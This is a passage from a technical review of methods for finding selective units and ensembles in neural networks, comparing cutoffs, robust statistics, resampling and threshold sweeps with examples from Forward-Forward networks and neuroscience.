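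Tosato and colleagues compare shared units to neurons with *mixed selectivity*, which respond in complex ways to combinations of features. A simpler explanation fits the garments equally well. A unit that detects long sleeves would respond to pullovers, coats and shirts, and would look unselective only because the dataset has no category for sleeved garments. Recomputing the index with the three garments as one category would test this. For a unit that gives 1 for each of the three and 0 for everything else, the index would rise from 0.64 to 1.

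Sharing therefore counts against calling a unit "coat-selective", but when the categories that share units look alike, it can be good evidence about which features the network uses. In the regularised BP network, even dissimilar digits share units, so there is less reason to think that the shared units detect a common feature.

Low selectivity needn't harm a network either. Leavitt and Morcos added the average class selectivity index to the training loss to raise or lower it directly. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut the index by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another network, trained on a harder dataset, lowering the index improved accuracy by over 2%. Raising it reduced accuracy in every network they tested. They also found that lowering the index did not merely move the selectivity from single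 units to combinations of units. These were convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, so the results may not hold for FF, but the results are a good reason not to treat a high index as a sign of quality.

### Selectivity in the Forward-Forward variants of 2026

Several recent Forward-Forward networks assign units to categories before training, so their selectivity is partly a design choice. In some convolutional versions, each class has its own fixed group of channels, and the layer predicts the class whose group is most active. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed groups waste capacity because they give every class the same number of channels and make it hard to learn features that several classes share.

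Ghader and colleagues' network instead learns a table of weights, with one row per channel and one column per class. Each row adds up to 1 and determines how much the channel's activation counts towards each class. The network is more accurate than earlier Forward-Forward networks of this kind. This supports the case for sharing channels between classes, though Ghader and colleagues also changed how the layers combine their predictions.

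A channel's selectivity can't be read directly from its row, because the row describes how the layer uses the channel rather than how the channel responds. A channel that is active for every image can have a weight of 0.9 for sandals, and one that is never active still has a row that adds up to 1. Because of that fixed sum, a channel that is equally useful for pullovers, coats and shirts can't have a weight above 1/3 for any of them. The class means are still necessary to find out what activates a channel.

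Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, go further in the direction of fixed groups. They train a small network on the image representations produced by CLIP, and each group of units processes only its own broad category. Disjoint groups are guaranteed here, so overlap can't serve as a check. Tang and colleagues look for finer distinctions within each category, for which they have no labels, and use language models to judge them:

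1. Find the 20 images that activate a unit most.
2. Keep the units whose 20 images are most similar to one another according to CLIP.
3. Have a language model describe each image and propose one explanation for the whole set.
4. Have two language models judge whether the explanation fits each description.

Across 430 units, the explanation fitted 82.9% of the images according to one judge and 82.4% according to the other. The judges agreed on 91% of the images, so the scores don't depend much on which model judges them.

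The scores are a form of precision, measured for a category that the model generates after seeing the images. They have the same weakness as precision, since a unit described as responding to water could miss most pictures of water and still score 100%. The scores also come from units that Tang and colleagues had already chosen for having similar images. In addition, the judges check each explanation against the same images the model used to write it. A useful control would be to pick random images, take the 19 images most similar to each according to CLIP, and put each set of 20 through the same steps. If those sets also scored about 0.8, the result would mainly reflect the similarity filter.

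## Effects of noise, partial responses and weak responses

A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same activation every time it processes the same picture. All the variation within a column of the sandal matrix therefore comes from differences between the sandal pictures, and "noise" means a response to something irrelevant in one picture, such as a bad crop or a wrong label. A real neuron is also noisy because it may respond to a picture once but not the next time. Much of the advice on noisy responses comes from neuroscience, so it needs some adapting for networks.

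### One odd picture

Unit D enters the ensemble at factor 1 because of a single spike of 0.80. Its leave-one-out mean is 0.126 and its other four activations are zero, so any spike above five times 0.126, or 0.63, is enough to include it. At factor 2 the spike would have to exceed 1.26, which a ReLU unit can reach. D's median would stay at zero regardless of the spike's size.

Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines it as the smallest share of bad values that can make an estimate useless, for example by making it arbitrarily large. One bad value can do this to the mean, but the median remains usable as long as fewer than half the values are bad. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) instead uses the largest share of bad values that an estimate can tolerate,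 which is more convenient for small samples. That share is zero for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five values. If two of five pictures give bad values, the median still lies within the range of the three good values, but a third bad value can move it arbitrarily far.

This worst-case measure assumes that a bad value can be arbitrarily large. A sigmoid activation can't exceed 1, so one picture among 1,000 can change a unit's mean by at most 0.001. A ReLU activation has no such limit. Tosato and colleagues used the median in 2023, when their units were sigmoid and the mean would have been fairly safe, but they used the mean in 2025 with ReLU units. The risk is probably small in practice, because they had about 1,000 test images per category. If D responded to only one sandal in 1,000, that response would have to exceed 126 for D to enter the ensemble at factor 1.

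The median is a better summary than the mean when a few responses are extreme, but it is less precise when responses vary mildly. If a unit's activations follow a normal distribution, the median of a large sample fluctuates about 25% more from sample to sample than the mean does.

### Units that respond to part of a category

Suppose that sandals 1 and 2 have high heels and the other three are flat. B then detects heels perfectly on these five pictures, but the median rule discards it, along with any other unit whose preferred subtype makes up less than half of the category.

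The mean-activation method keeps such units if the subtype is common enough. A unit whose activation is *h* for a share *s* of the pictures and zero for the rest has a mean of *sh*. B's leave-one-out mean is 0.114, so a unit in B's place with *h* = 1 passes at factor 2 if its subtype makes up more than 23% of the sandals.

D could also be a subtype detector. Its column would look the same if D detected platform soles and only sandal 1 had one. No statistic computed from five numbers can distinguish a rare subtype from an odd picture, but testing more pictures can. If D responds to 200 out of 1,000 sandals and nearly all of those 200 have platform soles, it is not responding to noise.

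Subtypes may matter more in some layers than in others. In their three-layer network, Tang and colleagues found first-layer units that respond to specific objects, such as eggnog, and second-layer units that group things by function, such as chains, knots, padlocks and hooks. Some third-layer units respond to water in the background, whatever is in front of it. If this pattern is general, a median rule will miss more units in early layers, where a unit may respond to only a small part of a labelled category. Ensemble sizes could then grow with depth merely because the units become broader. However, the evidence consists of selected examples from a network that takes CLIP's image representations as input rather than pixels.

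A partial response to a category needn't correspond to a subtype of that category. A water unit, for example, might respond to half the ducks and most of the boats, and look unreliable in both category matrices.

*On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* notes that trimmed means, which leave out the extreme values at each end, and quantiles other than the median have breakdown points between those of the mean and the median. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five activations leaves A at 0.90 and C at 0.30, lowers B to 0.33 and reduces D to zero. The leave-one-out rule then selects A, B and C at both factor 1 and factor 2. But any measure that keeps B also keeps a unit with two accidental spikes of the same height.

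Neuroscientists face the same choice. Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021), in *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties*, applied the response criteria of five published studies to one set of 16,923 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. The mice had watched moving gratings, with 15 repeats of each, while a fluorescent indicator tracked the activity of their neurons. Three of the criteria resemble a majority rule, a mean rule and a maximum rule:

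| Criterion | Neurons selected |
|---|---|
| Response clearly above baseline in half of the repeats | 6.3% |
| Mean response above 10% | 17.5% |
| Highest response above a low cutoff | 94.7% |

Both the cutoffs and the summaries differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. Mesa and colleagues describe neurons much like C, with small but reproducible responses, and others much like B, with large responses on only some repeats. Failing to respond to half of the repeats of one grating is a sign that a neuron is unreliable. But B's zeros come from different sandals, so a majority rule that makes sense for repeats of one stimulus can be too strict for a varied category.

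Mesa and colleagues ranked neurons by reliability using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.05 for A, 0.09 for C, 1.2 for B and 2 for D, so it separates the steady units from the others regardless of how strongly they respond. It is also zero for the sixteen background units, so it ranks them as the most reliable. The measure is therefore useful only after another rule has been used to establish that a unit responds.

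### Weak units and weak layers

C is weak compared with A, but a whole layer can also be weak compared with other layers. Multiplying every activation in the invented layer by 0.2 weakens the whole layer while keeping the ratios between units the same. The means become 0.18 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.06 for C, 0.032 for D and 0.01 for the background units.

The median and mean rules select the same units as before. Method 1's cutoff at a quantile of 0.95 falls from 0.87 to 0.174, and A's median of 0.18 is still above it. The leave-one-out rule at factor 2 again selects A, B and C, because each unit's mean and its leave-one-out mean shrink by the same factor. Method 2 with a radius of 0.2 selects nothing, because all the means now lie within 0.17 of each other. Every unit therefore has 19 neighbours and a density of 47.5, and the diagram is a horizontal line.

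Scaling the layer by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying the radius by five, and A already drops out of the original layer at a radius of 0.85. A radius of 0.04 would restore the original ensemble. The scaled layer could be just as useful to the network. Hinton's Forward-Forward networks rescale each layer's activity to a standard length before passing it on, so the next layer would receive the same input.

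This complicates a claim in the 2023 version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, which describes Method 2 as more sensitive to weak activations than Method 1. For a unit that responds steadily, Method 1 requires an activation above the cutoff *T*, and Method 2 requires a mean more than *ε* above the quiet units. If the quiet units have a mean of *b*, Method 2 is more sensitive when

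*b* + *ε* < *T*

The claim holds in the original layer, where *b* + *ε* is 0.25, well below the *T* of 0.87, and C passes one method and fails the other. In the scaled layer, the claim is false because *b* + *ε* is 0.21 and *T* is only 0.174. It is also false if the original layer has 48 background units instead of 16, because *T* falls to 0.05.

The claim therefore holds only if the activations are large relative to the radius and numerous enough to keep *T* high. Whether it held in the preprint's layers depends on the values of *T* there.

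Another advantage of Method 2 is that, because it uses the mean, it can find units like B, which respond at full strength to some pictures and not at all to others. These units have low means, so this advantage is easy to mistake for sensitivity to weak activations.

None of these methods shows whether a single weak unit matters to the network. In BP, if C's outgoing weights were three times as large as A's, the two units would contribute about equally to the next layer. Multiplying each unit's activations by the length of its outgoing weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) accounts for such differences. This product doesn't change when a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor.

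### A category left out of training

Weak responses matter most in a 2023 experiment by Tosato and colleagues, which tested whether ensembles form for categories a network has never seen. They trained a network on FashionMNIST with one class missing, then showed it pictures of that class. Method 2 found one active unit, with a mean activation of 0.34, compared with a mean of 0.43 for active units for the classes seen in training.

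The unseen class's mean of 0.34 could come from a steady response like C's, or from a full response to about a third of the pictures. In the second case, the unit would have detected something that some members of the unseen class share with the training data, such as a strap or a sleeve. The figure of 0.43 is ambiguous in the same way. The difference of 0.09 may well be chance, because one side of the comparison has only one unit. These figures therefore don't establish that the unseen class produces a similar but slightly weaker response, although that is the natural reading.

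The published version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* has stronger evidence because the result no longer depends on one class or on a selection made by eye. Tosato and colleagues held out each of the ten classes in turn, and all ten formed ensembles under the leave-one-out rule.

Still, the rule finds ensembles easily, even in an untrained network. If an untrained ReLU layer's weighted totals are normally distributed around zero, and each unit responds about equally to every picture of a class, about 21% of the units have a mean more than twice the layer mean. The sparsity condition would exclude such a layer, but only narrowly, so the ensembles for unseen classes are most informative in layers that are far sparser.

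Some of these ensembles could also consist of units that respond to similar classes. Pullovers, coats and shirts share units even when the network has been trained on all three, so a network trained without coats would probably respond to them with its pullover and shirt units. It would be generalising usefully without forming a new ensemble. The Jaccard index between the unseen class's ensemble and that of each seen class would show how much of the ensemble is new.

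Tosato and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to recover the missing class. The probes' accuracy on FF layers ranged from 0.51 to 0.92. The upper end shows that some layers contain a lot of information about a class they were not trained on. An accuracy of 0.51 would be far above chance if the probe had to choose among ten classes, but about chance if it had to answer a balanced yes-or-no question.

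A probe doesn't use a selection rule, so its success can't be a side effect of the factor or the radius. But because the probe can use every unit in the layer, its success doesn't show that the ensemble carries the information. Training one probe on the ensemble alone and another on the remaining units would test this. Many FashionMNIST classes are easy to separate without a network, so a third probe, trained on raw pixels, would show how much of the accuracy is possible from the images alone.

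### Cutoffs for nearly silent neurons

Many neurons in the human brain are almost silent during an experiment, which makes any response cutoff hard to justify. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) reanalysed recordings from patients who saw about 97 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. In the hippocampus, 1,019 of the 1,194 recorded units responded to none of the pictures.

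A model in which all the neurons respond to the same share of pictures fitted poorly, with a misfit statistic of about 510 instead of the expected value of about 4. A model with two populations fitted well. In that model, about 7% of the neurons responded to 2.6% of the pictures, and the other 93% responded to only 0.1%. A neuron in the larger group has a 91% chance of responding to none of the 97 pictures, so a lack of response is weak evidence about whether it would respond to something else. Magyar and Collins conclude that the neurons reported as responsive are an extremely biased sample. They add that the two populations may exist only relative to the pictures used, because a neuron that doesn't respond to famous faces might respond readily to music.

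Some studies exclude neurons with low firing rates before analysis. *Auditory Beat Stimulation Modulates Memory-Related Single-Neuron Activity* keeps only units that averaged at least two spikes a second in some part of the experiment, which removed 166 units and left 180. Its reasons are that quieter units would weaken the statistics and that their role is unclear. *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala* also uses a cutoff of two spikes a second.

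Such a cutoff can discard very selective cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired only once every two seconds on average, but produced 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge. Removing network units with a low mean over the whole test set is the equivalent mistake. A unit that gives 1 for every sandal and 0 for the other nine categories has an overall mean of 0.1, half that of an unselective unit that always gives 0.2.

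A purely relative cutoff can fail in the opposite direction. If a neuron hardly ever fires, both its baseline and the variation around it are close to zero, so a single spike may count as a large increase. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* guards against this by setting the firing-rate threshold at four standard deviations above the baseline mean or five spikes a second, whichever is higher. It also requires a median of at least two spikes over repeats of a picture. In a ReLU layer with mostly zeros, a small absolute minimum would likewise stop an activation of 0.001 from counting as a response.

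According to Magyar and Collins, a cutoff makes sense for a neuron that is usually quiet and sometimes much more active, with few borderline cases, and its responses should go well above the cutoff. By this standard, C is a better candidate than A once the other categories are included. C gives 0.05 for everything except sandals and at least 0.26 for every sandal, so a cutoff of 0.15 has a clear gap on both sides. A's activations for sandals overlap with those for everything else, so no cutoff separates them.

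### Resampling, input noise and plots

Resampling shows how much an ensemble depends on the particular pictures in the test set. The usual form, the *bootstrap*, draws as many pictures as there are in the category, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The researcher then repeats the whole selection, *including the calculation of the cutoff*, and records how often each unit passes. With five sandals there are only 3,125 possible draws, so the exact shares are easy to compute:

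| Unit | Median rule, quantile 0.95 | Mean rule, factor 1 | Mean rule, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 32% | 92% | 66% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| D | 0% | 67% | 26% |
| Each background unit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median rule never selects D, as its breakdown point suggests, but it selects A in fewer than half of the draws. The ensemble is unstable even though the median is a robust summary of each unit. A's median hardly moves, but the cutoff lies among A's own activations and rises to A's median or above whenever B's two sandals take up three or more of the five places. B itself passes in those draws, because most of its activations are then 1. Even with 1,000 sandals that repeat the same five patterns, A would pass only about half of the time, because the 0.95 quantile falls exactly at the boundary between two of A's values.

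D passes at factor 1 in 67% of draws, which is close to the chance that a draw includes sandal 1. In a large category, the chance that a draw includes any given picture is about 63%, so a unit that passes only because of one picture can't pass much more often than that. A unit that passes in 95% of draws depends on more than one picture. If D responded to 200 sandals out of 1,000, it would pass at factor 1 in almost every draw, as it should with that many responses.

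Splitting the pictures is another option. Mesa and colleagues used a random half of the repeats to find each neuron's preferred grating and the other half to measure its selectivity, then averaged the results of 50 splits. Without the split, many of the noisiest neurons had a perfect index of 1 for direction of movement because the other response in the denominator was zero, as it is for B and D with sandals. Their scores were much lower with the split. The inclusion criteria still affected the results, however, because the neurons that passed a strict criterion really differed from the rest.

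Adding noise to the input tests whether a response to one picture survives small changes to it. A researcher can make 50 copies of sandal 1, add slight random noise to the pixels of each, and record D's activations. If D still gives about 0.80, it is responding to something stable in that photograph, though perhaps nothing to do with sandals. If the spike disappears in most copies, it depended on the exact pixel values. The copies serve as repeated trials, so the median over copies of a single picture is a fair test of reliability that doesn't penalise units that respond to only one subtype.

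The noise should be weak enough that the network's classification rarely changes, and in Forward-Forward networks it should not change the label pixels. Noise also makes inactive ReLU units look slightly active. If a unit's weighted total is zero and the noise gives it a standard deviation of *σ*, its average activation rises from zero to about 0.4*σ*, because the ReLU sets the negative fluctuations to zero. In a layer with hundreds of such units, this can noticeably raise the mean rule's cutoff.

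Plotting all of a unit's activations often shows all three difficulties at once. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* sorts each neuron's responses from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. For the five sandals, units A and C would have nearly flat lines at different heights, B would have a step, and D would have a flat line with a jump at the end. Adding the other categories in different colours would show that C has a gap between the sandals and the other categories, while A does not.

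The same work summarises each curve by its skewness, which is high when most responses are low and a few are much higher. Over the sandals, skewness is zero for A and C, 0.4 for B and 1.5 for D, and rescaling a unit's responses doesn't change it. But D, which scores highest, has only one spike, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of skewness. For neurons in two macaque visual areas, skewness measured on 75 pictures correlated at 0.54 and 0.66 with the skewness a model predicted for 1.2 million pictures. Some of the disagreement must come from the model, but 75 pictures are also few for a measure that depends heavily on rare, strong responses.

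## Choosing a threshold and showing what happens when it moves

Resampling changes the pictures but keeps the same threshold. Varying the threshold on the same pictures takes less computation because the activations are already saved. To interpret the result, a researcher has to know which quantity the threshold holds fixed.

### What a cutoff holds fixed

Two layers can differ in ways unrelated to selectivity. One may have activations ten times as large as the other's, more idle units, or more test images. The table shows which of these differences can change the ensemble under each of six kinds of cutoff.

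| The cutoff fixes | Whole layer ×10 | One unit ×10 | More idle units | More pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An activation, such as 0.5 | can change | can change | same | same |
| A share of the unit's own maximum, such as 80% | same | same | same | can change |
| A quantile of all values in the layer | same | can change | can change | same |
| A number of units, ranked by mean | same | can change | same | same |
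| An effect size, such as *d*′ above 0.6 | same | same | same | same |
| A significance level, such as *t* above 7 | same | same | same | can change |

Where a cutoff's entry in the table is "can change", it can't be used to compare layers that differ in that respect. An absolute activation cutoff works within one layer, for example to compare categories, but rarely between networks. The radius in Method 2 belongs in the same row of the table. A cutoff of zero is an exception, because rescaling the activations does not change which units exceed it. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this cutoff, counting a ReLU unit as active when its activation is above zero. The drawback is that even background units count as active, as in the invented layer.

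Setting the threshold at a pooled quantile makes it independent of the layer's scale but limits the size of the ensemble, as Method 1 did. Idle units affect a cutoff that keeps a fixed share of the layer, but not one that keeps a fixed number of units.

Although effect size looks best in the table, it ignores how strongly a unit responds, so a unit whose activation never exceeds 0.001 can pass. It also depends on how varied the pictures are, because *d*′ divides by the spread of responses, which is smaller for uniform portraits than for holiday photographs. Effect sizes can therefore be compared between networks tested on the same pictures, but much less reliably across different sets of pictures.

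A threshold set as a share of a unit's own maximum activation needs to be chosen with care. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) fed 1,370 pictures of scenes to an image classifier and recorded the highest activation of each of 64 units. Pictures that reached at least 80% of this maximum became positive examples for the unit, and those at 20% or less became negative ones. They say they chose these percentages ad hoc. A reasoning program then looked for a label that separated the two groups. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its cutoffs were 8.72 and 2.18, and its label was "cross_walk".

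A threshold set at a fraction of a unit's maximum activation depends on the number of pictures, because the maximum comes from a single picture and tends to rise as more are added. Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 100 pictures, the highest activation is typically about 7.5, and 16% of pictures exceed 80% of that value. Among 10,000 pictures, the highest is typically about 8.9, and only 2% exceed 80% of it.

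Two of the published figures also contradict each other. In a final test on new photographs of crosswalks, 43 of 47 reportedly activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or higher, yet the median activation for these photographs is 4.13. If most of them had reached 8.72, the median would have too. The columns for unrelated photographs suggest that the test instead counted every activation above zero. For all 20 units in the table, the median in these columns is zero when the listed share of activating photographs is below 50% and positive when it is above 50%, as expected from such a count. If so, the test used a much weaker cutoff than 80%, which makes it less surprising that so many unrelated photographs passed (85% for one unit).

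### Significance cutoffs and the number of pictures

The earlier formula for *t*, turned round, gives the standardised difference that a cutoff requires with *n* pictures per category:

*d* = *t* √(2/*n*)

With *n* = 288 pictures per category, √(2/*n*) is 1/12, so *t* > 7 requires a difference of more than 7/12, or about 0.58, standard deviations. With four times as many pictures, √(2/*n*) is 1/24, and the same cutoff requires more than about 0.29 standard deviations.

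A cutoff of *t* = 7 is less strict than its *p*-value suggests. With 288 pictures per category, the two-sided *p* is about 7 × 10⁻¹². But if the responses are normally distributed, a unit that barely passes responds more strongly to the face than to the object in only 66% of random face-object pairs. With four times as many pictures, the same cutoff corresponds to 58%, where chance would give 50%.

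Unit A, which hardly distinguishes sandals from anything else, has a *t* of 5.7 with 288 pictures per category, so it fails at *t* > 7. With 1,152 pictures per category, its *t* is 11.3 and it passes. Converting the cutoff to *d*, or at least reporting *n*, makes studies easier to compare.

### A sweep against the human brain

The most thorough recent test of a selectivity cutoff comes from Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They asked whether units that pass a brain-imaging localizer also respond like the brain regions that pass it. Their localizer had the same make-up as the one Prince and colleagues used, and a unit counted as face-selective if it passed all five comparisons at *t* > 7. (Because there were only half as many scrambled pictures, that comparison required a difference of 0.71 instead of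 0.58.)

All 35 pretrained models had face-, body- and scene-selective units, which kept their preferences on a second set of pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty then took 515 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner, averaged the selective units' responses to each photograph, and correlated these averages with the average responses of the matching brain region. The regions' responses agreed almost perfectly from person to person, with median correlations, after correction for measurement noise, of 0.98 for the face region, 0.99 for the body region and 1.01 for the scene region. (The correction can push a value slightly above 1.) The best model's correlations were lower than these by 0.32, 0.25 and 0.31, respectively.

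Because a cutoff of *t* > 7 might let in too many weakly selective units, Dipani and Ratan Murty varied it from 3 to 11 in steps of 2, separately for the models and the brains. Higher cutoffs left fewer but more selective units, and the gap persisted in all 25 combinations. On a stricter measure, which compares how a set of units and a brain region arrange the photographs by similarity, the smallest median gaps at any combination were 0.41 for faces, 0.56 for bodies and 0.69 for scenes.

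Varying the two cutoffs separately was a good decision. A voxel's *t* value depends on scanner noise and the amount of scanning, so *t* > 7 in a brain and *t* > 7 in a noiseless model need not mean the same effect size. Showing all 25 combinations avoids having to decide which pair is fair. However, the layer of each model was chosen for how well its units at *t* > 7 matched the brain, and the same layer was used for the other cutoffs. A different layer might have done better at *t* > 11, though it would have to do much better to close gaps of this size.

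The finding about *untrained* networks is more sensitive to the cutoff. At *t* > 7, none of 20 randomly initialised models met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes. Several had no selective units at all, which implies that others had some, and such units were easier to find at *t* > 3. Prince and colleagues, with the same number of pictures per category, found that the untrained units passing their test had a mean *t* of 6.6. Quadrupling the pictures would roughly double this mean, and many untrained units would then clear a cutoff of 7. The finding that untrained networks have no selective units therefore depends partly on the use of 288 pictures. The preferences of the units found at *t* > 3 didn't consistently carry over to new pictures, which is better evidence against selectivity in untrained networks because adding pictures to the localizer would not by itself change it.

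Sweeping the threshold doesn't show how much the selected units depend on other choices, such as the localizer. When Dipani and Ratan Murty kept *t* > 7 but switched to a second localizer, made from frames of colour videos, they got very different sets of units, which overlapped less than sets from two halves of the same localizer did. They also found that the models' face units exaggerate the difference between human and animal faces compared with the brain's face region, which may help explain the gap for faces.

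### Lowering the cutoff changes what a unit seems to detect

The cutoff can also determine which concept a unit is assigned. *Network Dissection* labels a unit with the concept that best overlaps its top 0.5% of activations. Its successor, Compositional Explanations, looks for combinations of concepts, such as "cat or car, and white". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports that the top 0.5% is still the common choice, along with ranges found by clustering the activations.

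La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, lowered this cutoff in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, for 100 random units. As the cutoff fell, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They conclude that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. They argue that the larger marked area doesn't explain the change by itself, because colours and objects cover similar areas in the pictures.

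A control by La Rosa and colleagues suggests that chance plays a part too. They divided each unit's activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest, and labelled each cluster separately. In a ReLU network, 93% of the lowest clusters and 37% of the next received labels such as "black or blue or grey". In untrained networks, every cluster received this kind of label. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat these as default labels, which the search returns when there is nothing to find. If default labels become more common at low cutoffs, we would expect a shift towards colours.

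The overlap score is a Jaccard index over positions, so marking more positions can raise it by chance alone. If a unit's marked positions are unrelated to a concept that covers 10% of the picture area, marking the top 0.5% gives a score of about 0.005, and marking the top 50% gives about 0.09. Compositional Explanations reported an average score of 0.08 for the labels it found at the usual cutoff. Scores at different cutoffs therefore need different baselines, and an untrained network is a convenient source of them.

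Some label changes may also come from the search, which doesn't try every combination. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of earlier explanations were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

None of this makes lower activations irrelevant. When La Rosa and colleagues blanked out one cluster at a time, the network changed its prediction for 9.7% of pictures with the lowest cluster and for 11.6 to 13.8% with each of the others, so the middle clusters mattered about as much as the highest. And a count of units with a single meaning depends heavily on the range. Earlier work had found that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. Over the full range, La Rosa and colleagues put it at about 85%, judging by hand and warning that the judgement is subjective. (Five labels also offer more chances for a mismatch than one does.)

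For some units, no single cutoff can isolate the category of interest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a language model neuron's activations often form a separate bell-shaped distribution for each concept, with limited overlap. If a unit gave about 0.3 for sandals and 0.8 for coats, any cutoff low enough to include the sandals would also include the coats, but a range such as 0.2 to 0.4 would include only the sandals.

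### Four cutoffs that failed

Failed cutoffs seldom get into print, which makes an appendix by Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, unusually useful. Its main subject is how to trace the predictions of language models to single units. The appendix, titled "Ash heap", describes methods that seemed sensible and gave wrong answers, including four cutoffs:

- **The midpoint of a unit's possible range.** The units operated in the lowest seventh of that range, so the cutoff measured how often they were silent.
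- **A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile.** This discarded the top 1% of responses, which for a selective unit is the entire signal.
- **Bins with equal numbers of values.** These gave fine resolution where most values lay instead of where the signal was, and the results went up and down as the number of bins grew.
- **Three standard deviations above the mean.** This suits a distribution with a long upper tail. For a symmetric one it discards half the evidence, because the low responses are as informative as the high ones.

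The second failure could easily happen with images. A unit that responds to only one of a thousand categories is active for about 0.1% of a balanced test set, so its 99th-percentile activation is its resting level.

Oskin advises plotting the distribution before choosing a cutoff and building in a check that the result must pass. For the bins, the error from rounding values to their bin must shrink whenever the number of bins increases. An equivalent check for the methods in earlier sections is that a stricter cutoff must never add a unit.

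Oskin also doubts cutoffs that keep a fixed number of items. For a typical unit in the main model, the response spread over about 115 of 512 candidate tokens (words or pieces of words). The top eight tokens accounted for 18% of the response and the top 32 for 42%, with no obvious cutoff. Whether a token ranks eighth or ninth is therefore close to chance, so Oskin reports results for a range of list lengths.

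The results also depended on the summary statistic. Averaging a unit's activation over contexts finds the tokens that drive it most strongly, while ranking the tokens within each context and averaging the ranks finds those that drive it most reliably. In the main model, the two top-eight lists overlapped by 63%. Switching from average activation to average rank lowered one of the main scores, which measures agreement between the tokens that drive a unit and those predicted from its weights, from 52.4% to 34.6%.

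Two statistics are too few to establish that each unit has two sets of tokens. Oskin tried six and found that the four based on activation size agreed with one another, while the only one based on order gave different results. The appendix doesn't describe how the sixth behaved. The agreement among the four is limited support, because they all respond to the same large activations.

The invented layer shows a similar disagreement. By mean activation, B comes second among the 20 units and C third. Ranking the units for each sandal and averaging the ranks puts C second, with an average rank of 2.6, while B falls to 12.1, behind the background units at 11.1. Changing the threshold cannot resolve this disagreement because it does not change the order of the units under either method.

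### How to run a sweep

A sweep takes five steps:

1. Plot the scores of all units in the layer, and mark where the usual cutoff falls.
2. Write down the conclusion to be tested, such as "FF has smaller ensembles than BP/FF".
3. Move the cutoff from a value that admits most units to one that admits none, repeating every step that depends on it.
4. At each value, record the ensemble's size, its Jaccard index with a reference set, and whether the conclusion holds.
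5. Look for a plateau, a stretch where the ensemble hardly changes, and report the range of cutoffs over which the conclusion holds.

Here is the result for the invented layer under the leave-one-out rule, with the factor-2 ensemble as the reference:

| Factor *k* | Ensemble | Size | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | all units | 20 | 0.15 |
| 0.38 to 1.27 | A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1.27 to 2.52 | A, B, C | 3 | 1 |
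| 2.52 to 3.52 | A, B | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3.52 to 10.3 | A | 1 | 0.33 |
| Above 10.3 | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds no information to the one before it. When membership depends on a single score, each stricter ensemble lies inside the looser ones, so the Jaccard index is the smaller size divided by the larger. The *overlap coefficient*, which *When Stability Fails* (2026) uses alongside the Jaccard index to compare sets of genes, divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. It is always 1 for nested ensembles, so it adds no information either.

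The index becomes informative if the reference comes from different pictures. A researcher can split the sandals in half, build the reference from one half at the usual cutoff, and run the sweep on the other. The index at the usual cutoff then shows how much the ensemble varies from sample to sample, and a drop at another cutoff matters only if it is larger than this variation. The variation can be large. Oskin found that a unit's top-eight list from eight contexts matched the list from eight others by only 64%, and by 86% with 96 contexts in each sample. In *RACE* (2026), the top 1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons chosen from 10 programming problems had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with those chosen from all 378, and the index was 0.82 with 100 problems. Both indices are inflated because the 378 problems include the smaller samples.

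Large ensembles also overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain a share *s* of the units have a Jaccard index of about *s*/(2 − *s*), which is 0.0005 for the top 0.1% and 0.026 for the top 5%. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the neurons most important to each of 46 tasks. At the top 0.1%, tasks of the same broad kind, such as two reasoning tasks about physical objects, shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. They report the same pattern at thresholds from the top 0.05% to the top 5%. But at 5%, chance alone would produce nearly the 3.0% overlap that tasks of different kinds had at 0.1%, so the ratio of same-kind to different-kind overlap should shrink even if the neurons are just as specialised.

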